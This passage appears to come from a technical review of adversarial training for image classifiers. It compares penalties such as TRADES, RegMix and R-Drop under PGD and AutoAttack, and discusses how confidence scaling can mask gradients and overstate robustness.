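The averaged teacher has the best-supported gain in robustness, since it improves AutoAttack accuracy with both base methods and keeps almost all the clean accuracy. The rows for augmented copies overstate the penalty's benefit, because the networks without it also had weaker augmentation. With TRADES, the penalty may be unnecessary. Tack and colleagues report that TRADES reached 48.50% under AutoAttack when they started AutoAugment only halfway through training, compared with 47.68% at the end of training with their penalty.

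A penalty that is too strong or starts too early lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues normally leave theirs out for the first 100 of 200 epochs and then increase its weight gradually. When they began in the first epoch, clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 79.46% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.75% to 49.63%. A teacher's predictions are poor early in training, so matching them helps the student little. Applying the full weight at once at epoch 100 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. On CIFAR-100, the version of RegMix with the clean term gained only 0.56 points of AutoAttack accuracy and lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy.

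Some gains disappear under a stronger attack. When Zhang and colleagues retested the augmented-copies penalty on TRADES, accuracy rose from 53.28% to 54.38% under 100-step PGD but fell from 49.57% to 49.34% under AutoAttack. In RegMix's tests on the WideResNet at a limit of 16/255, the version with the clean term was 1.25 points above the baseline under ten-step PGD but 0.22 points below it under AutoAttack.

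Changes in confidence could produce such discrepancies. In the cat-and-dog network, the two sub-models that keep one unit each have a two-way KL divergence of 0.075. Dividing every score by five lowers it to 0.005, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.017. Neither change affects any decision, so the network is no harder to fool. Dividing the scores makes the network unconfident, like the one that Tack and colleagues trained with a KL penalty. Multiplying them makes it overconfident, which can cause gradient masking, and also lowers the cross-entropy loss whenever the answer is right. An experiment that adds R-Drop to adversarial training should therefore report average confidence alongside AutoAttack accuracy.
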